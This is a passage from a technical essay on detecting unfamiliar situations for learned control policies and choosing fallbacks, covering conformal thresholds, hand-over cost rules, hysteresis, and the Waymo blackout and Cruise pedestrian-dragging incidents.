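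The calibration episodes must represent good behaviour. Agia and colleagues collected 50 successful runs for each simulated task and removed those in which the robot succeeded in an unacceptable way, for example by damaging a box while closing it. When they calibrated on the human demonstrations instead, false alarms increased significantly because the policy's own runs differed from the demonstrations.

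### A limit on false alarms is not a limit on missed dangers

Conformal calibration on normal data limits false alarms but not missed failures. In one of Agia and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to close boxes of unusual sizes, and STAC caught 99% of the failures. In another, the robot had to cover an object, and STAC caught only 12%, because the robot often put the cover in the wrong place without changing its plan. The false-alarm rates were nearly the same, 6% for the boxes and 7% for the cover, so checking them alone would not have revealed the difference.

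The limit also applies only while conditions stay normal. Agia and colleagues tested a novelty detector that compares the policy's features with those from the calibration runs. It raised no alarm in 98% of successful runs with ordinary boxes, but raised one in every successful run with boxes of unusual sizes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates a world model's uncertainty on whole trajectories and likewise notes that its guarantee holds only for in-distribution data.

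To limit missed dangers, engineers have to calibrate on dangerous examples. Luo and colleagues did this for a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. They predicted where the cars would go, computed a safety score from the predicted distances and set the warning threshold using recorded situations that really did become unsafe. The probability of missing a new unsafe situation is then at most

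ε + 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of unsafe examples and ε is a setting that the engineer chooses. With 30 examples, setting ε to 0.017 keeps the limit below 5%. Luo and colleagues used about 50 unsafe examples in most of their experiments, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered a warning.

With too few examples, the system has to warn almost constantly. Luo and colleagues prove that with n examples, a rule based only on the order of the scores must flag at least 1 − (1 + n)ε of safe situations to keep the rate of missed dangers below ε. With nine examples and a limit of 5%, it must flag at least half of safe situations. The guarantee also requires the new danger to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. If the recordings contain only cars that brake suddenly, the guarantee does not cover a rider who refuses to give way.

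### A guarantee of detection from normal data

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim to guarantee detection using data from the training environment alone. Their detector uses *conditional variational autoencoders*. Each one compresses the next state s₂ into a probability distribution over hidden variables and rebuilds s₂ from a sample of that distribution, with the current state s₁ as an additional input. The action is not a separate input because the finished policy determines it from s₁. Transitions that were common in training should have low reconstruction errors. The method has four steps:

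1. Train N networks, each from its own random starting weights, on transitions that the policy produces in the training environment. The experiments used five.
2. Run the policy in that environment for M steps, compute all N reconstruction errors at each step and sort the M × N errors.
3. Take the error with rank δMN, rounded down, as the threshold.
4. In deployment, raise an alarm if none of the N errors for a transition is below the threshold.

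Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05 and M is 1,000, the threshold is the 250th smallest of 5,000 errors, so about 5% of the errors on ordinary transitions fall below it. At least one of a transition's five errors therefore falls below the threshold at most 25% of the time. The detector would flag at least 75% of ordinary transitions, or 54,000 an hour at 20 decisions a second. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce the false-positive rate.

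The calibration shows only how often *ordinary* transitions reach the threshold. Inferring a 95% detection rate from it requires assuming that unfamiliar transitions have errors at least as large as ordinary ones, and Bouman and Heskes found autoencoders that violate this assumption. Even if it holds, the 95% applies to a single network, and because all five networks must agree, the guaranteed rate is only 75%. The calibration steps also follow one another in the same runs, so a new step is not exchangeable with them.

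An engineer could instead set δ to 0.95, which would put the threshold near the top of the calibration errors. At most about 5% of ordinary transitions would then raise an alarm, provided they were exchangeable with the calibration data. This would be the usual conformal limit on false alarms, but the guaranteed true-positive rate would also be only 5%.

### Where the 17% comes from

Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks. For each task, they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random changes to the policy's actions and 500 with altered physics, such as different gravity or wind. The table gives the average AUROC for the two kinds of alteration.

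| Task | Prashant and colleagues | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The claimed improvement of up to 17% is the relative increase over PEDM on LunarLander, from 0.648 to 0.762. DEXTER did slightly better than PEDM on that task, so the increase over DEXTER is 16%. The paper's claimed improvement of at least 8% on CartPole is also relative to PEDM, and the increase over DEXTER is about 6%.

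The new detector's lead over DEXTER comes mostly from the tests with altered physics. DEXTER was better at detecting changed actions on every task except LunarLander, scoring 0.829 against 0.768 on Ant, for example. A separate test required the detectors to distinguish rare states with very random outcomes from common states with predictable ones. The new detector scored highest on three tasks, but it only narrowly beat the dropout method of Sedlmeier and colleagues on LunarLander, by 0.852 to 0.850, and it lost on Pendulum, by 0.797 to 0.823.

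These results support using the detector to rank transitions. They do not test the guarantee, because AUROC does not depend on δ. Testing it would require fixing δ in advance and counting the alarms in altered and unaltered episodes. Prashant and colleagues also found that predicting two steps ahead made detection more accurate but slower, so their method, like the others, involves a tradeoff between speed and accuracy.

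### A threshold based on the policy's failures

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, sets the threshold using states where the learned policy does badly. The policy controls generators, batteries and voltage equipment in a simulated local electricity network, with one decision an hour and 24 decisions per episode. An ensemble of critics with dropout produces B predictions for each action, and each prediction is a whole distribution of possible returns. The epistemic uncertainty is

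u = (1/B) Σ_b W(P_b, P*)²

where P_b is one predicted distribution, P* is their average and W measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose that one prediction gives returns of 8 or 12 with equal probability and another gives 18 or 22. Their average is 13 or 17, each prediction is 5 away from it, and u is 25. The variance within each prediction is 4, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

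To set the threshold, Zhang compares the learned policy with a reference policy on held-out states. He keeps only the states where the learned policy earns clearly less reward or is clearly worse at staying within the power network's limits, such as those on voltage. The threshold is the lower ε quantile of the uncertainty in those states. With 100 such states and ε = 0.10, the learned policy would stay in control in about ten of them, and a conventional optimisation program would take over in the rest.

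| ε | Episodes with a handover | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 0.20 | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The excess constraint cost is the additional cost of breaking the network's limits, compared with the reference policy. At ε = 0.10, the handovers also removed 90.7% of the shortfall in reward. Handing over a random 61.5% of episodes would remove at most about 61.5% of the excess on average, so the uncertainty helped select the right episodes. But these figures do not show how many handovers were unnecessary.

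Like Luo and colleagues' method, this one aims to limit missed failures rather than false alarms. It uses a plain quantile without their correction for the number of examples, so it gives no formal guarantee for new states. The calibration states came from simulated stresses such as demand surges and price spikes, and other kinds of failure may have lower uncertainty. Engineers also have to recalibrate for every newly trained ensemble because the scale of the uncertainty differs between ensembles.

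At the same false-alarm rate per decision, a system that makes decisions more often will raise more false alarms. In Zhang's detection results, with a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar episodes, the largest ensemble flagged 5.8% of ordinary ones. Each episode is a day, so that is one false alarm about every 17 days. At the same rate per decision, a vehicle that makes 20 decisions a second would have more than 4,000 false alarms an hour.

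Kernel density estimation on the policy's features detected unfamiliar episodes almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.977 against 0.986. But the critics' uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, while the correlations for four novelty scores, including kernel density, were between −0.16 and −0.22. Raising the threshold on the critics' uncertainty will therefore tend to remove alarms for the least harmful cases first, an advantage that raising it on a novelty score would not offer.

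### A weight instead of a threshold

A hard alarm needs a cut-off whether the score comes from an external detector or from the policy's own networks. The variance penalty that Lütjens and colleagues use needs none, but the designer has to choose its weight instead. In the earlier example, the shuttle could pass close to a person on a scooter or take a slower route around her. The weight determines how much variance it accepts before it goes around:

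| Weight on the variance | Goes around when the variance exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.016 |
| 400 | 0.009 |

The weight therefore works like a threshold that moves with the other costs. If the route around her took one second longer, the shuttle with a weight of 200 would accept a variance up to 0.026. This flexibility helps when the extra second matters, but it makes the shuttle's caution harder to predict from the weight alone.

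Mistakes are usually less disruptive with a graded penalty than with a hard alarm, but conformal calibration cannot set the penalty's weight directly because there is no alarm rate to limit. Engineers would have to try several weights on ordinary trips and count how often each one changes the route. Too much weight on uncertainty can also stop a robot from doing its job, as it did with Kahn and colleagues' simulated drone.

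## What the policy should do after an alarm

After an alarm, the shuttle can switch to a simpler controller, as Richter and Roy's robot did, or keep planning but penalise uncertain actions. It can also slow down, get help from a human or a slower planner, or try to return to familiar situations. Each response needs different information from the detector.

| Response | Signal it needs | What else it needs |
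|---|---|---|
| Switch to a simpler controller | One score for the whole situation | A controller that copes with the situation |
| Penalise uncertain actions | A separate estimate for each action | A planner that compares actions |
| Slow down | One score, or an estimate for each speed | Conditions in which slower is safer |
| Ask a human or a planner | One score, early enough to wait for an answer | A free helper and a safe way to wait |
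| Return to familiar states | A score that changes as the vehicle acts | Time to try several actions |

A single novelty score for the whole scene can trigger the brakes or a call to an operator. But a planner choosing between actions needs a separate estimate for each action, like those from the collision networks of Kahn and colleagues and of Lütjens and colleagues.

### When handing over pays

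Let p be the probability that the policy fails if it stays in control, and q the probability that the fallback fails. C is the cost of a failure, and R is the running cost of the fallback, such as the delay it causes even when it works. Staying with the policy has an expected cost of pC, and handing over has an expected cost of R + qC. The shuttle should therefore hand over when

pC > R + qC

or, after dividing by C, when

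p > q + R/C

Suppose a failure carries a penalty of 1,000, running the fallback carries a penalty of 5, and the fallback fails 1% of the time. The expected penalty for handing over is then 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15, so the shuttle should switch to the fallback when the policy's failure probability is above 1.5%. The other rows in this table change one of these invented figures.

| Situation | R | q | Hand over when p exceeds |
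|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet path | 5 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Stopping would block a junction | 50 | 1% | 6% |
| Wet leaves, unreliable braking | 5 | 10% | 10.5% |

On black ice, where the emergency brake is as likely to fail as the policy, q equals p and handing over never pays.

On the quiet path, the shuttle should act on an alarm even if 98 of every 100 alarms are unnecessary, because a p of 2% is enough to justify the fallback there. A detector with many false alarms can be useful if the fallback is reliable and causes little disruption. At the junction, acting on the same detector's alarms would do more harm than good.

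Estimating p is the hard part, because a novelty score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of failure. Engineers can convert scores into probabilities of failure only by recording how often the policy fails at each score. SEVI's critic estimates something closer to p, but it also needed recorded failures.

The rule also assumes that the policy must hand over control immediately or not at all. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 5 metres per second towards a child 10 metres away, and its brakes can stop it in 2.5 metres. The policy can stay in control for the next 1.5 seconds without making the fallback any less likely to work. In that time, the child may step aside or the detector may collect better evidence. The policy has to hand over while the fallback can still help, so how q is changing matters at least as much as its current value.

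### The dispute over switching

Lütjens and colleagues consider switching abrupt and unpredictable, so they penalise uncertain actions instead. But they describe their penalty as a way to avoid interventions by "an underlying safety controller". They assume the vehicle still has such a controller and want it to intervene less often, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

The main argument for switching to a fallback is that engineers can test it separately from the policy. They can test an emergency brake from many speeds and on many surfaces, for example, and the results remain valid after someone retrains the policy. A variance penalty can't be tested separately, because whether it keeps the shuttle safe depends on the same learned networks that may be wrong about the rider.

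Besides checking the fallback by itself, engineers need to know which states it can succeed from. A brake that works on a straight path, for example, may make the shuttle skid if the alarm comes in the middle of a turn.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, mapped these states for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The fallback policy only keeps the robot balanced. For each state, a network estimates whether this policy would return the robot to a stationary upright posture within three seconds. In one version, the network outputs the probability that balancing would fail, which is q in the hand-over rule. Because the estimate concerns only the fallback, the same monitor can protect the robot under any task policy that is less robust than the fallback.

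The network learned in a simulator, where ordinary runs of the balancing policy covered too few states. Placing the simulated robot in arbitrary postures could make its body overlap with the ground and produce unrealistic physics, so Feng and colleagues trained a second policy to knock it off balance instead. This policy shifted the robot's hip joints and pushed its torso until the robot reached states where the network was uncertain but did not confidently predict a fall. They then ran the balancing policy from those states, retrained the network on the results and repeated the process for 30 rounds. In a test with hard pushes, the share of recoverable states that the network correctly identified rose from 67% to 89%.

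The monitor switches to balancing when recovery looks doubtful or when its uncertainty is high. Feng and colleagues tested it on a healthy walking policy and on a degraded one with noisy, intermittent sensor readings. Each row below summarises 4,096 simulated trials, and the last column gives the share of trials with a switch divided by the drop in falls.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials with a switch | Switches per fall prevented |
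|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | None |
| Healthy | 0.15 s | 3.0% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 24 |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% | 6 |
| Degraded | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% | 4 |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% | 4 |

If a fall is 200 times as bad as an interruption, as in the shuttle example, switching is worthwhile even if it takes 24 switches to prevent one fall. But a robot that stops walking in 93% of trials is hardly doing its task, so the monitor cannot make a poor policy useful.

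Feng and colleagues report that the monitor predicted every fall of the healthy walker, but in the test with the longest pushes it prevented only about a quarter of the falls. They attribute the remaining falls mostly to the strong randomness of the simulation and expect fewer on a real robot. For the real G1, they present a demonstration but no failure rates. They concede that the network's outputs are uncalibrated, so an estimated 10% risk of failure need not mean that one attempt in ten fails. An engineer therefore could not yet use these estimates directly in the hand-over rule.

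### Switching back and forth

A system that switches controllers after an alarm also needs a rule for switching back. With a single threshold, it may alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the shuttle's score varies randomly around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each new score is as likely to be above the threshold as below it. If the scores are independent and the shuttle makes ten decisions a second, it will change controllers about five times a second. Neither controller will run long enough to finish a manoeuvre, and the shuttle may jerk between braking and accelerating.

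The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means setting separate thresholds for switching the fallback on and off. The fallback might take over when the score rises above 0.7 and return control only when it drops below 0.5. In the example, the score would have to fall four standard deviations below its average before the policy regained control, which would happen about once every 53 minutes.

Separate thresholds work less well when the fallback changes the score. If the shuttle brakes to a standstill, its surroundings stop changing and the score may drop to 0.3, even though the rider is still in front of it. The policy then takes over, drives towards her and sets off the alarm again, so the cycle continues, though more slowly than before. A very low threshold for switching off can keep the fallback on for too long. If ordinary scores in a busy square are about 0.55, a shuttle that enters under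 the fallback will stay under it until it leaves the square.

It can help to base the decision to return control to the policy on something other than the score. The G1 keeps balancing until it is stationary, even if its estimated risk falls sooner. The shuttle might wait until the path ahead has been clear for three seconds. The policy may also need help to resume. If emergency braking leaves the shuttle diagonally across the path, a position it never encountered in training, returning control puts the policy in another unfamiliar situation.

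### Returning to familiar states

A novelty score for the whole situation cannot rank actions in advance, but a vehicle can try an action and see what happens to the score. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021), in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, use this to steer a simulated car away from obstacles that were absent from its training. Their system measures the reconstruction error of an autoencoder and works as follows:

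1. Fit a curve to the last 15 errors and extend it seven steps into the future. Take over from the policy if at least the last three predicted errors are above a threshold.
2. Apply a combination of throttle, brake and steering, and measure how fast the error rises or falls.
3. Update a statistical model of how each action affects that rate, giving older measurements less weight.
4. Choose the next action, favouring untried ones at first and the most promising ones after about five steps. Continue for 30 steps in all.

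The system minimises the error's rate of change rather than the error itself, because the error may rise whatever the car does. If there is no room to swerve, braking at least makes the error rise more slowly.

Maguire and colleagues tested the system in nine scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, each with a different stationary obstacle, such as a vending machine or a car. A vehicle that took no action hit the obstacle every time.

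| Test | Collisions avoided | With random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h, automatic alarm | 71% | 24% |
| 30 km/h, manual trigger | 69% | 25% |

The reconstruction error therefore contained useful information about what to do, although the experiment did not compare the method with simply braking hard. The system typically detected an obstacle from about 8 metres away. On a dry road, a car travelling at 20 km/h can stop in a little over 2 metres, so full braking would probably have avoided most of these collisions. Maguire and colleagues say they were not trying to build the best obstacle avoidance system, and their method could still help where nobody knows in advance which response is right.

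Familiarity is also an imperfect goal. In some runs, the error dropped sharply when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left the camera's view. That was good driving in this test because the obstacle could not move. If a shuttle turned until its camera no longer showed the rider, its score would also drop, but she might still ride into its side.

### Asking a planner

Asking for help is useful only if the helper has knowledge the policy lacks. In *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) combine a trained policy with a language model that plans several steps ahead. Their system, PACT, plays FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole.

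PACT measures the policy's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. It runs the network N times and compares each set of action probabilities pᵢ with their average p̄:

U = (1/N) Σᵢ D(pᵢ‖p̄)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If every run gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, U is zero, although the entropy is at its maximum. If half the runs give "left" 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the average is again 0.5, but U is 0.37. Unlike entropy, U can therefore distinguish a choice between equally good routes from disagreement between runs about which route is good.

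When U is above a threshold, the agent waits up to a time limit for a plan. The language model proposes one action at a time, and a hand-written simulator computes where each action leads. PACT then checks that the whole plan is feasible, avoids the holes and reaches the goal. Once a plan passes, the agent follows it without using the policy. If the agent slips off the planned route, the language model guides it back to a point on the route.

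The policy had trained on 100 maps that did not appear in the test. The table gives average rewards, where 1 means the agent always reached the goal. ASK, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, queries the language model for a single action whenever the policy is uncertain. SayCan also uses the language model's suggestions one step at a time.

| Method | 6 × 6 grid | 6 × 6, slippery | 8 × 8 grid |
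|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Policy alone | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| ASK | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SayCan | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Language model alone | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

ASK did worse than the policy alone on all three grids, although Gavenski and colleagues claim that its result on the large grid confirms the benefit of asking selectively. An uncertainty alarm that leads to bad advice is worse than no alarm. PACT and SayCan used the language model about equally often on the slippery grid, for 58% and 60% of actions, so the number of requests does not explain PACT's success. Gavenski and colleagues attribute it to checking whole plans and committing to them, which also keeps the agent from switching at every step.

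The experiment gives little evidence about the uncertainty alarm. According to the introduction, high uncertainty starts the planner, but in the detailed description the planner runs from the beginning and uncertainty only makes the agent wait. Once a plan is finished, it takes over even if the policy is confident. PACT also has a simulator of the game, which the policy lacks. With that simulator, an ordinary search program could probably find a safe route through 36 or 64 squares without a language model, but Gavenski and colleagues did not test such a program. On a campus, someone would have to write a simulator that predicts how pedestrians behave, and that simulator might be wrong about the rider for the same reason as the policy.

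### When many vehicles ask at once

YRC-Bench penalizes an agent for every step the expert takes but assumes that the expert is always available. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when human helpers are unavailable. Waymo's robotaxis and the Cruise vehicles discussed below show how fallbacks behave on real streets, but they are large engineered systems rather than pure reinforcement learning policies, and neither case shows how well a novelty detector works.

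Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that a vehicle that asks for confirmation waits until a remote assistant replies, which is usually soon. Some signals were already dark at noon, but Waymo reported no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above their usual number. Some vehicles then waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

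Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, though not all were at dark signals. In over 96% of cases, the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is incompatible with Waymo's count of 829 vehicles. The agency probably counted stops as vehicles. It also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

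Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. It is reasonable for one vehicle in an unfamiliar situation to stop and request help, but this fails when the same event stops hundreds of vehicles, because they all need the same remote assistants. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo has about 70 of these assistants, or one for every 12 vehicles that passed through the area. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others.

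A queue can form suddenly. Suppose one operator answers requests from a fleet of shuttles and needs 30 seconds for each, so she can answer 120 an hour. At 100 requests an hour, she keeps up. If a power cut raises the rate to 180, the queue grows by 60 an hour, and a shuttle that sends a request an hour into the outage waits 30 minutes.

The hand-over rule can take this into account through the running cost. If every minute of blocking a junction costs 5, a one-minute wait justifies asking when p is above 1.5%, but a 30-minute wait costs 150 and raises the threshold to 16%. A vehicle that uses the same threshold on both days will ask far too often during the power cut. Waymo's changes address this by letting the company mark a region as having a blackout, which gives vehicles more context and reduces their requests, and by alerting staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

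### Stopping, pulling over and braking

Leaving the road can keep a vehicle from blocking an ambulance, but it can also injure someone. Cruise's vehicles often pulled over after a collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked hard but also hit her. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a collision detection subsystem determined whether the vehicle stayed still or pulled over, depending on the kind of collision. It misclassified this one as a side collision and made the vehicle pull over with the pedestrian underneath. The vehicle dragged her about 20 feet, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's regulators.

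According to the recall report, the vehicle should have stayed where it had stopped. Standing still had been the problem at San Francisco's dark junctions, so neither stopping nor moving is safe in general. A system with several fallbacks has to recognise which one the situation calls for, and it has to do this when its picture of the situation is least reliable. In this case, the engineering firm Exponent found that the pedestrian had fallen out of view of the vehicle's lidar, the laser sensor that detects objects, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

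Cruise changed the software so that a vehicle would remain stationary in the same circumstances. It had estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare. To check a fallback separately, engineers therefore have to create dangerous situations on purpose, in a simulator or on a test track, including some where the software misidentifies what has happened.

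Braking can also cause an accident. Another recall report by Cruise describes three cases in which a vehicle braked hard because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, and a rear-end collision followed. For the campus shuttle, q for an emergency stop therefore depends on what is behind it. If a cyclist is following closely, slowing gradually may be safer than braking hard, even with the rider ahead. A novelty score for the view ahead contains no information about the cyclist behind, so the shuttle also needs a rear-facing sensor and a fallback that uses it.
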